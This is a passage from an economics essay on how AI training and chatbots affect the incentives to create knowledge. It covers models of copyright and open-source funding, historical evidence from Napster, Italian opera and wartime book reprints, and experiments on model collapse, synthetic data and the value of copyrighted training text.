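Gans separates small AI models from large ones. A small model, such as a chatbot built on the transcripts of one television series, draws on sources that its developer can identify. The creator decides how much to invest in quality, and then the two sides negotiate. With or without copyright, they will agree to use the work whenever it makes them jointly better off. Copyright determines what happens if the talks fail. Without it, the developer can take the work anyway, so the creator expects a poor deal and invests less.

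Copyright therefore raises the quality of both the content and the AI product. If the AI product leaks half the time and the benefit to training (γ) equals 1, Gans's equations put the quality of the creator's work at 0.125 without copyright, 0.44 with it and 0.75 at the social optimum. Quality under copyright falls short of the optimum because the creator pays the whole cost of it before negotiations begin and gets only part of the resulting gain. Gans, like Dai and colleagues, finds that strong rights are better for creators than free use but still not enough, although the shortfall has a different cause in each model.

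A large model learns from so much material that negotiating over each source is impossible, and nobody knows in advance whose sales it will hurt. Strict copyright then keeps the content out of training altogether, while free use weakens the creator's reason to invest. In the worked equations, free use is better for society if

γ > E[ρ]² / (2(1 − E[ρ]))

where E[ρ] is the expected rate of leakage. If the expected rate is 10%, a training benefit above 0.006 is enough to justify free use. At 50%, the benefit has to exceed 0.25, about 45 times as much. Gans uses the same reasoning to explain why a teacher owes nothing to the authors of the textbooks she learned from: her lessons are unlikely to cost them many sales.

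Gans's preferred rule lets AI firms train on everything but requires them to compensate creators whose losses turn out to exceed a threshold. A lower threshold is better, provided the AI firm can still make a profit. With the threshold near zero, creators invest as much as under full copyright, and the firm can still use all their work.

This rule needs reliable proof of harm. In the model, everyone learns the exact rate of leakage once the AI product is on sale. In practice, the analyst would have to show which engineers would have bought her report if a chatbot had not answered them. Gans counts some systems that use retrieval as small models, because their operators can identify the documents involved. Retrieval, the fastest way to bring in news, is therefore also where tracing and licensing are most practical. Tracing and licensing would still do little for the analyst's headline figure,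 because copyright does not protect it and the magazine also printed it.

The best rule may also change over time. Liang and Lu summarise a model by Yang and Zhang (2025) that considers both how freely firms may train on existing works under fair use (the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying) and whether AI outputs can be copyrighted. In this model, generous fair use can benefit society when training data are abundant, but it backfires when new human work is scarce. Generous fair use could therefore suit a century of digitised newspapers but be a bad rule for a subject that only a few people still report on.

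### Knowledge that nobody sells

AI models also learn from work that people give away. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) studies open-source software, which anyone may use and adapt for free. Its developers often earn money because users notice their work. Somebody who reads the instructions for a package, a reusable piece of software, may then hire its developer or pay for an advanced version. In vibe coding, an AI agent selects and assembles the packages, and the user may never learn their names.

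In one model, a developer pays to build a software package, learns its quality, and releases it if the expected reward covers the cost of documentation and upkeep. AI makes existing packages easier to use, which also makes new ones cheaper to build because developers build them partly from old ones. But if a share v of users work through AI, the developer's reward per user falls to 1 − v times its former level.

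If only developers use AI, it just lowers the cost of development, so more people develop software. The outcome reverses once users adopt it too. If 70% of use goes through AI, the cost of development falls by about 12%, but the reward per user falls by 70%. The lower cost can offset only about an 11% fall in reward. With the same settings, Koren and colleagues' formulas imply that the number of shared packages drops by 70% and that users end up about 36% worse off, even though AI makes each package about 49% more useful to them. As an early sign of this pattern, they cite Tailwind CSS, a web-design tool whose downloads kept growing while visits to its documentation fell.

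To keep development at its old level, people who use packages through AI would have to bring in at least 84% as much money as direct users do. Alternatively, developers would have to get 84% of their income from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. Koren and colleagues favour a scheme modelled on the music service Spotify, in which AI companies would share subscription revenue with developers according to use. Coding agents already identify the packages they load, so crediting developers would be far easier than crediting the original source of a fact that has been copied through three websites.

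The decline depends on Koren and colleagues' assumption that using a package through AI is a closer substitute for using it directly than one package is for another. If the opposite were true, their formulas would show users gaining from AI in the long run. Their estimate of how easily packages replace one another comes from a study of video games, because no direct estimate exists for open-source software. They also assume that people must still design the software and oversee the work, based on a 2025 survey of experienced developers, but coding agents have improved a great deal since.

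In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), nobody earns anything from sharing knowledge. People learn in order to make their own decisions, and they add to common knowledge as a side effect. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants her own system to work, but her explanation on a public forum can help thousands of others. Good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own case, and knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. For example, a patient's test results are useless to a doctor who does not understand the disease.

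General knowledge also goes out of date. If Xₜ is the precision of what a community knows in period t, then

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + new contributions) + Σ²

where Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. A community that stops contributing sees its stock shrink towards zero.

In this model, AI gives people accurate advice about their individual cases. People who receive it can sensibly learn less, and they are better off today. But they also contribute less to general knowledge, so the next generation inherits less of it. Learning is then less rewarding for that generation, so they learn less too.

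Whether knowledge keeps shrinking to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. The threshold is a 4% cut in effort for each 1% fall in the reward. When the stock of knowledge is already small, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. If people cut effort by 2% for each 1% fall in the reward, halving the stock reduces their actual effort only by half. That is more than enough to maintain the smaller stock, so knowledge recovers. If they cut effort by 6%, their actual effort drops to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

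Below that line, more accurate advice lowers the stock of knowledge but does not cause a self-reinforcing collapse. Above it, a community has a tipping point, and more accurate advice moves the tipping point closer. Once accuracy passes a certain threshold, knowledge collapses however much the community started with. A response of more than 4% is very strong, since a 10% fall in the reward would then cut learning by over a third. The analysis is purely theoretical, so it does not show which fields are that sensitive. Acemoglu and colleagues expect less sensitivity where professional standards require years of training, as in medicine.

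In the model, the accuracy of AI advice should be limited, because better advice helps at first but can do harm later. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) sets out the resulting policy of a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. A regulator would need to know roughly where the tipping point lies, and would be withholding advice that helps each person who receives it. Better forums, open repositories and search tools are much easier to accept. In the model, they always improve welfare because each contribution reaches more people.

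### What the models take for granted

| Model | What creators live on | What the AI firm decides | What would weaken the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Payments from one AI firm | The price of content | Rival buyers, or a separate price for original work |
| Liang and Lu | Not modelled | Nothing | AI that goes beyond its sources |
| Gans | Sales to readers, plus a licence fee for small models | Quality, price and, for small models, licence terms | Harm that creators cannot prove |
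| Koren and colleagues | Attention from direct users | Nothing | Grants, or payment for use through AI |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Not modelled; they learn for their own use | Nothing | Learning that continues regardless of AI advice |

None of these models includes an AI company that pays for new knowledge to keep its future answers good. In three of them, the company makes no decisions, and the company in Dai and colleagues' long-run model ignores the future.

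The models also leave out lead time. Knowledge goes out of date in two of them, but no creator profits from having it first. Like Jones and Tonetti's framework, the models therefore fit the transformer figure poorly.

The most important assumption in these models is that new knowledge comes from people. Dai and colleagues assume that original insight comes from scarce human expertise that AI tools cannot multiply. Liang and Lu's systems can only rearrange what people have made, and Koren and colleagues keep human designers in charge of software. Gans's AI firm can train without the creator's work, at a higher cost, but it competes with her only by leaking what she wrote.

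Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension on synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems generate. Their examples are fields in which a computer can check the results, such as the game of Go and formal mathematical proof. Machines add a fixed amount to general knowledge each period, so the stock of knowledge cannot collapse to zero. More accurate advice still discourages learning and lowers the stock, but the stock can stay high if machines add enough. Suppose the world changes at a rate that limits the stock to 1. With no human effort, machine contributions of 0.1 per period would sustain a stock of 0.27, contributions of 1 would sustain 0.62, and contributions of 10 would sustain 0.92.

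In this extension, the machines' contribution stays the same no matter how accurate AI advice becomes. In reality, the same technical progress could improve both the advice and the machines' contribution. If that contribution grew fast enough, better AI would increase the stock of knowledge even as people learned less.

Society could then be better informed while people who sell knowledge earned less. Dai and colleagues' equations cannot represent this outcome, because in them a fully original contribution is worth as much to the AI firm after a million others as the first one was. In a field where a few good sources are enough, findings made by machines would compete directly with the analyst's. An intermediary could do little for her there, because the AI firm would lose very little by turning down its offer.

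## What happened when knowledge was copied or published before AI

Copying became cheap long before AI, and economists have studied several cases in which creators lost control of their work to test whether they then produced less. The results vary, largely because the cases differ in how the creators earned a living and in what else was changing at the time.

### Recorded music after Napster

Napster appeared in 1999 and let people copy songs from one another's computers without paying. US revenue from CDs and other physical recordings fell from $12.8 billion that year to $5.5 billion in 2008, according to the economist Joel Waldfogel's *Bye, Bye, Miss American Pie?* (2011). Digital sales made up some of the loss, but total revenue was still a third below its 1999 level. CultureCase's *Explaining the decline in music sales due to file-sharing* (2016) summarises Stan Liebowitz's review of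 about a dozen studies. Liebowitz blamed file-sharing for all of the early fall and most of the later one. Whatever the cause, a record company could expect to earn much less from a new album, and by Arrow's reasoning it would then invest in fewer good ones.

Waldfogel found no decline in the quality of new music after Napster. He counted the albums from each year since 1960 that critics later put on lists such as the best of the decade, and compared the years after Napster with the earlier level and trend. In a second paper, *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012), he added two measures based on sales and airplay instead of critics' opinions. These assume that people keep buying and playing music from a good year for longer. If songs from 2003 got more airplay at the age of five than songs from 1998 did at the same age, 2003 was probably the better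 year. None of the three measures fell after 2000, and two of them rose, according to Digitopoly's *Is the Sky Falling?* (2011).

His explanation is that recording, promoting and distributing music became much cheaper over the same years. The fall in studio costs that Boldrin and Levine cite fits this account. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* contrasts the major record labels, which give cash advances and pay for professional recording, tours and radio promotion, with independent labels that do without most of this. Low costs matter because nobody can tell in advance which acts will succeed. Suppose one new act in twenty is excellent. A label with $10 million can try ten acts at $1 million each and find an average of 0.5 excellent acts, or try 200 at $50,000 each and find an average of ten. If the label loses a third of its budget, it can still expect to find between six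 and seven at the lower cost per act.

However, cheap copying and cheap production arrived together, and no country had one without the other. Waldfogel's results therefore can't show whether music would have been even better if record companies had stopped the copying. They also measure only what listeners got, not what musicians earned. Musicians could still sell concert tickets, and copied songs may have helped them do so.

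### Copyright and Italian opera

Nineteenth-century Italy allows a comparison between states with and without copyright. Soon after Napoleon began his Italian campaign in 1796, France annexed Lombardy and Venetia, which became part of a new republic. In 1801 the republic adopted French copyright law, which gave composers exclusive rights for life and their heirs another ten years. In 1804 France replaced its older laws with a civil code that kept copyright where it already existed but did not introduce it elsewhere. States that came under French rule after 1804 had the same rulers, language and culture as Lombardy and Venetia, but no copyright until the 1820s at the earliest.

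Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, collected records of about 2,600 operas from eight Italian states. Their main comparison covers 677 operas from 1781 to 1820. After Lombardy and Venetia adopted copyright in 1801, their number of new operas rose by 157% compared with the six states without it. Conversable Economist's *Lessons about Copyright from the History of Italian Operas* (2020) reports the change as a rise from 1.4 to 3.6 new operas a year. Before the law, supply and demand for operas had looked similar in the two groups of states. Some composers moved to the states with copyright, but most of the increase came from the same composers writing more.

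Without copyright, a theatre paid a composer once, when he delivered the score. The law let him charge for every later performance too, which gave him a reason to write operas that theatres would want to revive. In *Does Copyrights Increase Creativity?*, a summary of their research, Giorcelli and Moser write that Rossini, when he felt that the theatres of Naples were paying him too little, announced that he would give them pieces with nothing new but the variations. The quality of operas rose along with their number on all three of the measures Giorcelli and Moser used: an opera's place in a standard reference work on notable performances, whether the Metropolitan Opera in New York staged it in the twentieth or early twenty-first century, and whether Amazon still sold it in the 2010s.

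When the remaining states adopted copyright between 1826 and 1840, their output rose as well, which makes it less likely that the first result was due only to wartime conditions in two states. Output did not rise after later extensions of the copyright term, and if anything it declined. Under the 1801 law, a composer of average age could already expect about 39 years of protection, and few operas stayed popular for longer than that.

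Payment for opera was easy to collect because theatres were few, performances were public, and nobody could stage *The Barber of Seville* without Rossini's score. A journalist or analyst who sells facts has none of these advantages. Writing an opera got no cheaper in 1801, whereas the cost of recording an album collapsed after 1999, so the two histories are compatible. Better pay drew more work from opera composers, and lower recording costs may have kept good music coming even as labels lost revenue.

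### Cheaper science books

Copyright also makes existing work more expensive for people who want to build on it. During the Second World War, the United States let its publishers reprint science books with enemy-owned copyrights. American firms bid for six-month licences and produced exact copies in German, which most US scientists could read at the time. The average price fell by 25%, and some prices fell much further. A set of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry went from $2,000 to $400, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science*.

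Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, measured how scientists used the cheaper books. They compared citations by authors writing in English, who were the most likely to benefit, with citations to the same books by authors writing in other languages. They repeated the comparison for Swiss books, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral. If English-speaking scientists had simply begun to cite more foreign work of every kind, the Swiss books would have gained English-language citations too.

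The reprinted books each gained an extra 0.202 English-language citations a year, according to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021). This was a 67% increase, which implies a base of only about 0.3 citations a year. The estimated response to price is very large, though it varied between versions of the paper. Each 10% cut in price was associated with 43% more citations in the 2017 draft and 38% more in a 2018 research brief. Much of the effect came through libraries at less affluent institutions, which could now afford the books. Scientists may cite a book partly because it is easy to get, so citations alone could overstate how much new science the programme produced. But the number of new PhDs also grew faster near libraries that held the reprints.

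The wartime programme is good evidence that cheaper access to knowledge leads to more knowledge, even when the price falls by only a quarter. It doesn't show whether people would write such books for less money, because the German authors had already written them.

### What a discovery loses once everyone has it

Finance allows a more direct measurement, because a discovery's value to the people who use it appears in their returns. Researchers have found many characteristics of companies that predict how their shares will perform. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these predictors from 80 published studies. For most of them, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares predicted to do best and bet against the fifth predicted to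 do worst. Every predictor used publicly available data, so publishing a study added only the knowledge that the pattern existed.

The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the years the original researchers studied, and 26% less between the end of that period and publication. McLean and Pontiff treat this first drop as the most that statistical flukes could explain, since researchers who search through enough data will find some patterns by chance. Flukes may explain less of it, because some traders had probably seen drafts and started to use them. After publication, returns were 58% lower than in the original period. McLean and Pontiff estimate that publication itself accounts for at least the difference between the two drops, 32 percentage points.

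That figure is a share of the return the original researchers reported, part of which may never have been real. Just before publication, the average portfolio was still earning about 0.432% a month. Publication reduced this by about 0.187 percentage points, or 43%. By this measure, a trader who already knew of the pattern lost a little under half its value when everyone else could read about it.

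To check for other causes of the decline, such as cheaper trading or the growth of hedge funds, McLean and Pontiff removed every change that affected all the predictors in the same month. The drop after publication was still 53%. Trading in the relevant shares also increased after publication, as did bets against those with poor predicted returns. Returns fell less for portfolios of small, volatile or thinly traded shares, which are costly to trade. This agrees with Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that prices cannot reflect everything that informed traders know.

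The loss was also slow. Returns in the first two years after publication were about the same as just before it, and fell further only in the third year. McLean and Pontiff caution that these yearly estimates are less precise because each uses only a small part of the data. Their data end in 2013, and newer discoveries seem to fade more. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* found that the fall in a strategy's risk-adjusted returns was five percentage points larger for each year later it was published. Traders may have become quicker to copy published work. Later researchers may also have published more flukes, and the study found signs of this.

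A stock predictor is an extreme case, because each trader who uses it moves the price and leaves less profit for the next. Most knowledge holds its value better. A surgeon who adopts a safer technique, for example, loses nothing when other surgeons do the same. The analyst's figure for transformer delays is somewhere in between, because any number of utilities can plan around it but only one can take the next place in a manufacturer's queue.

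The professors who discovered the predictors did not need the trading profits, because universities paid their salaries and publication helped their careers. Publication may also have benefited society by making share prices more accurate. Traders who had been using the predictors privately lost profits.

### How much innovators keep, and how they keep it

Innovators rarely capture much of the value of their work. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus compared profits with productivity in US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. They captured around 7% at first, and competition then reduced their extra profits by roughly a fifth each year. Consumers received nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products. The estimate is an average inferred from economy-wide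 figures, so individual innovators may have kept far more or nothing.

A small share can still cover the cost of producing the knowledge. If the analyst's report saves utilities $10 million, 2.2% of that is $220,000, well above the $60,000 the report cost in the earlier example. She needs only 0.6% to break even. It matters to her whether cheap copying pushes her share below that level, and how she keeps her share.

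In two large surveys, American manufacturers reported how they protected the returns from research. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues questioned 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, who rated each means of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Means of protection | Average score for new processes | Average score for new products |
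|---|---|---|
| Patents that prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Patents that bring in royalties | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Cutting costs through early production experience | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Secrecy worked better for processes than for products because a factory can hide its methods, but competitors can buy a new product and take it apart. Patents did best in the chemical industries. Product patents scored 6.5 for drugs, compared with 3.5 for motors, generators and controls. Drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most managers rated product patents above every other means of protection. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because anyone can check whether two molecules are identical, while lawyers can argue at length over whether two complicated machines work in the same way.

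These scores are opinions, and one manager may give a 5 where another would give a 4. The sample also left out companies without publicly traded shares. Start-ups may depend more on patents because they have no sales force or service network to rely on instead.

Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, reached a similar result from a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories. They asked each laboratory what share of its innovations each method had protected effectively. For new products, the average answer was about 53% for lead time, 51% for secrecy and 35% for patents. Factories, sales teams and service networks, which economists call complementary assets, also ranked above patents. Secrecy did much better relative to the other methods than it had in the earlier survey.

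So most of the respondents' companies earned money from research by selling something else that depended on it. A rival who learned how a new pump worked still had to build a factory, train a sales force and persuade customers to switch. People who sell only text or data have no factory that a rival would need to match. Their nearest equivalents are a reputation, a list of subscribers and the ability to answer follow-up questions.

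Stronger protection does not always produce more innovation. Levin and colleagues cite the semiconductor industry in the 1950s and 1960s, when companies built quickly on one another's advances. They doubt that the industry could have moved so fast if each inventor had been able to stop others from using its work.

### How copying by AI differs

People who copied a song through Napster got the band's own recording. If they liked it, they had a reason to look for the band's next album or buy a concert ticket, which only the band could supply. The American reprints of Beilstein also reproduced the original work. An AI model can replace the original with something new. After training on many songs, it can produce others in a similar style, and after reading several reports on transformers, it can write another. The user may then need neither the original nor its author's next work.

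This weakens the most reassuring explanation of what happened to music. Cheaper production helped musicians because listeners still wanted recordings by people, and people could now make them for less. If AI cuts the cost of making a song or a report, it does so for everyone with access to a model, including people with no musical or professional training. Listeners might still get at least as much good music as before, but musicians' savings may not make up for the income they lose, because other suppliers' costs have fallen too.

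AI can also cut authors off from their audience. Giving copies away makes money only if people know whose work they are using. Napster's users searched for songs by artist name, so copying spread the name along with the music. A chatbot's answer may spread a finding without bringing its author recognition or visitors. This does the most harm to publishers who rely on advertising or donations, because they have already given up charging for copies.

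The kind of copyright that earned Italian composers money is also harder to apply to AI models. A theatre announced which opera it was staging, so the composer knew whom to charge. When a model draws on thousands of works to write a paragraph, usually nobody can tell which ones.

The speed of copying matters most for lead time, which the managers in both surveys rated highly. Traders took about two years after publication to start reducing the average stock predictor's returns further. Chatbots with web search can relay a news story on the day it appears, and an automated trading system could test a newly published predictor just as quickly. Secrecy and production experience are less exposed, because a model can't learn a process that is kept inside the factory, and a rival using the model would still need a factory and experience running it. Manufacturers may therefore keep more of their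 old protection than writers and analysts do.

The benefits of access could be much larger too. The wartime programme cut book prices by a quarter for people who could read German and had a library nearby. A chatbot can translate a finding, explain it and answer questions about it for almost nothing, wherever the user lives. If scientists responded even a fraction as strongly as they did to the cheaper books, society would gain much more new research.

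But the German authors had finished their books before the programme began, so they could not have planned for it. People writing today know that a model may be trained on their work as soon as they publish it. They can keep it private, sell it to a single client, or spend their time on something else.

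## Training experiments on the value of human data

When writers withhold their work, an AI company loses whatever that work would have added to its models. Researchers have tried to measure this loss in two main ways. Some train models on text that other models wrote, to test whether new human writing is necessary. Others leave a whole class of human works, such as newspapers, out of the training data and measure how much worse the model becomes. Today's language models could not exist without human writing, so its total value is very large, but the marginal value of almost any single work is too small to measure.

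### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "model collapse" for the decline of models trained on model output, and in 2024 they published the best-known evidence of it.

For example, suppose there are 100 reports on transformer faults, and one of them describes a rare fault. A model trained on these reports learns the correct frequency, 1%, and writes 100 new reports. On average, one of the new reports will describe the rare fault, but there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none will. If that happens and the next model trains only on the new reports, neither that model nor any later one can learn that the fault exists.

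If two of the new reports describe the fault, the next model will learn a rate twice the true one, but the fault can still vanish in a later round. The chance that it has vanished is 53% after two rounds and more than 80% after ten. A fault that appears in half of the reports is safe for much longer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse in general to this kind of gradual loss of information about the real data.

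Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, summarises the stages that researchers have observed in language models. Rare patterns thin out first, while average performance seems stable. Later the output becomes narrower and less accurate, and in extreme cases nonsensical. The first stage is easy to miss because a test made up mostly of common questions would hardly show it.

### Keeping the original data

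The rare fault disappears only because each model is trained without the reports used to train the previous one. AI companies don't need to discard old reports. If they keep the 100 original reports and add 100 synthetic ones per round, at least one of the 1,100 reports will still describe the fault after ten rounds.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that collapse no longer occurs when synthetic data is added to real data instead of replacing it. The paper shows this exactly for a simple model that fits a line to noisy data. If each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after 20 rounds is 20 times the error after the first. If the data accumulates, round n adds only 1/n² as much error as the first round, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error.

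Other researchers doubt that this protection is complete. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that models may need fresh real data in every round. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that the most dramatic collapses often result from the unrealistic practice of replacing all the real data. They worry more about the slow loss of rare cases, such as small languages and minority views. They cite an estimate that AI had generated about 30% of the internet's content by 2025, so companies that collect text from the web cannot easily avoid AI-generated text.

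Jarvis and colleagues also use a theoretical model from Dohmatob's group to estimate how much more data is needed when some of it is synthetic. With real data alone, cutting a model's error to a tenth takes ten times as much data. If a tenth of the data is synthetic, it takes a hundred times as much. If commercial models behaved like this, a collection of text known to be written by humans would become more valuable as synthetic text spread, especially in a language with few writers.

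Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, calculate how much human data would guarantee that a model stays close to the human original. In their theory, every round adds human and synthetic data in a fixed ratio. The ratio they require depends mainly on the frequency of the rarest case the model has to keep. If that case makes up 1% of human data, and the model's output follows its own estimated probabilities, their formula requires more than 20,000 human items for every synthetic one. For a case half as common, it requires about four times as many.

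No company could meet such a requirement and still benefit much from synthetic data. But the formula gives an amount that is certain to be enough, and a much smaller amount may also work. The theory also covers an unlimited number of rounds, whereas a company can test each new model and change the mixture if the model has lost something.

### Rewriting human text

Large training experiments have produced good results with far more synthetic data than this. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with between 100 million and 3 billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens each. They compared training on ordinary web pages with training on two kinds of synthetic text. The first was existing web pages that a model had rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers. The second was new textbook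 chapters that a model had written from keywords. The researchers scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

Models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained only on ordinary pages, at least with large amounts of data. Training only on rewritten pages gave no such advantage, and training only on textbooks did markedly worse than training on ordinary pages. In tests of more closely spaced mixtures, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%, or a little over two human tokens for every synthetic one.

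Text rewritten by a model with 8 billion parameters was better for training than text rewritten by one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model's text was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. Among the models being trained, larger ones tolerated less synthetic text than smaller ones.

These results cover only one round, so they cannot rule out a loss of rare cases over several generations. The ordinary pages were also unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad writing. Kang and colleagues compare the rewriting to aggressive filtering.

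Yu and Xiong (2026) used a stronger comparison in *RePro*. They used a standard quality filter to select the best 7.2 billion tokens from 72 billion tokens of web text. A small model, trained to improve the writing without changing its meaning, then rewrote all 72 billion tokens, and the filter selected another 7.2 billion from the result. They doubled these amounts for the largest of the three models they trained. Adding the rewritten text to the human text raised average scores on 22 tests by 14.5% for a model with 400 million weights, 4.1% for one with 1.4 billion and 3.7% for one with 2.8 billion. Adding another 7.2 billion tokens of the original human text instead made the two smaller models slightly worse.

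So pages that had no marginal value in their original form gained some after a machine rewrote them. Yu and Xiong estimate that their method makes good human text go two to three times as far. The method still needs an original to rewrite, so people remain the source of the content. But a company that can get more out of the text it already has has less need to buy another article of the same kind.

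### Checking what models write

Companies usually filter synthetic text before they train on it, which can improve the model as well as prevent collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image model on 500 pictures of handwritten digits. The model generated new digits, a checking program kept the most realistic tenth, and the model trained again on those. After 40 rounds, it scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on 60,000 real pictures. Without the checker, quality deteriorated severely.

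Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a language model of 135 million weights that summarised news stories. In each round, they trained it on the one-eighth of its summaries that most closely matched human-written ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. It made no meaningful progress when trained on unselected summaries.

In both experiments, the checker drew on much more human work than the model had started with. The best image checker was trained on 60,000 real pictures, and the summary checker compared the model's summaries with human ones. The models improved because the checkers' choices passed some of this human knowledge on to them.

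Yi and colleagues prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated checking pulls the model towards whatever the checker believes. Suppose the true wait for an electrical transformer is 120 weeks, the model's first estimate is 150, and the checker believes it is 110. If each round halves the gap between the model's estimate and the checker's, the estimate goes from 150 to 130, 120 and 115, and then towards 110. The error falls from 30 weeks to zero, then rises to almost 10. More rounds cannot remove this error because the checker is wrong, so someone has to find out the true wait.

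Synthetic data may therefore shift some of the demand for human knowledge from writing text to judging it, and a good judge can influence far more text than she could write.

### Leaving out newspapers and books

Norway has run one of the most direct tests of how much whole classes of published work contribute to a model's performance. Publishers' organisations complained to the government in late 2023 about the use of their material, and the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence that could guide a compensation scheme. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each and tested them on 28 tasks in Norwegian, including translation, summaries and general knowledge.

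The researchers' base collection had 40 billion words and left out protected books and newspapers controlled by publishers. An extended collection added these and more text in other languages, for a total of 82 billion words. The researchers trained one model from scratch on each collection for the same number of steps. They also trained the base model further on particular kinds of work.

| Protected works added | Words in those works | Change in average score |
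|---|---|---|
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| All books and newspapers (extended collection) | 26.1 billion | +6.73% |

Nonfiction books raised the score by 3.22% on their own, but by only another 0.15 percentage points when the training data already included newspapers. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if models learn many of the same things from books and newspapers. In that case, a nonfiction publisher would have much more to offer by bargaining before the newspapers did than after.

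The comparison between the base and extended collections is the fairest because both models had the same amount of training. The models in the other rows had about 16% more training than the base model, which may account for some of their gains.

The gap between the two collections almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model that a French company had already trained mostly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B may have learned so much from other text that more Norwegian added little, or that its undisclosed training data may already have included similar works. If the first explanation is right, publishers in a small language have less leverage over a company with a strong English model. If the second is right, the experiment understates what the publishers' works contributed.

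Training on nearly 5,000 instructions and example answers prepared by research assistants also narrowed the gap. A modest amount of material written for training may therefore replace part of what a model would have learned from published work.

After hearing the results, some rights holders objected to the public release of models trained on their newspapers. The researchers removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the base collection and trained new models, which performed about as well as the old ones. The removed text was part of the newspaper material that had helped to show that protected works were valuable.

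The negative result for fiction may be due more to the choice of tests than to fiction itself. Adding novels made the model's writing more varied, but the tests did not cover creative writing or plot comprehension. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests that cover both.

Researchers also disagree about how to test the value of English books. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) compared how well GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models filled in missing names from books inside and outside Books3, a collection of pirated books. Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that this measures memorisation of particular books, not performance. His objection is fair if the question is what books add to a general assistant, but a reader who asks about a little-known novel needs a model that remembers it.

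### The effect of one book

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. An expert witness for Meta estimated that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, and called this no different from noise.

The 0.06% is better read as an upper limit on a book's value than as an estimate of it. Two models can score slightly differently for reasons unrelated to the book, such as the order of the training data. If every book added 0.06%, fewer than 1,700 books would double a model's score, and Meta's collections held many more than that. The average effect must be far smaller, and an experiment on one book is unlikely to detect it.

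Meta was nevertheless eager to train on books. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes books as especially valuable training data because they are well written and keep a consistent style and structure over long stretches, which helps a model work with long texts. One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

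Both findings can be true because the benefit of more data diminishes. Kang and colleagues describe the loss of a model of fixed size as

L = B/D^β + E

where D is the amount of training data, B and β are constants, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose D is a million similar books and β is 0.3. Removing one book raises the avoidable part of the loss, B/D^β, by about 0.00003%. Removing half of them raises it by 23%, and removing 99% of them makes it four times as large. Each author could truthfully be told that her book made no difference, and the same company could be desperate to keep the collection.

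### Dividing the credit

The simplest way to value one item is to train a model with and without it. This fails when items overlap. Suppose the analyst's report and the magazine's summary both give the wait for a transformer, and a third document gives the price of copper. Knowing the wait is worth 60 points to a model, and knowing the price is worth 40. Removing either the report or the summary loses no points, because the other still has the figure. The method therefore gives the analyst and the magazine zero each and leaves 60 of the 100 points unassigned.

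Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, adds the items in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it is added. The report comes before the summary in half of the orders and adds 60 points only in those, so its average is 30. The summary also gets 30 and the copper document gets 40, so the shares now add up to 100.

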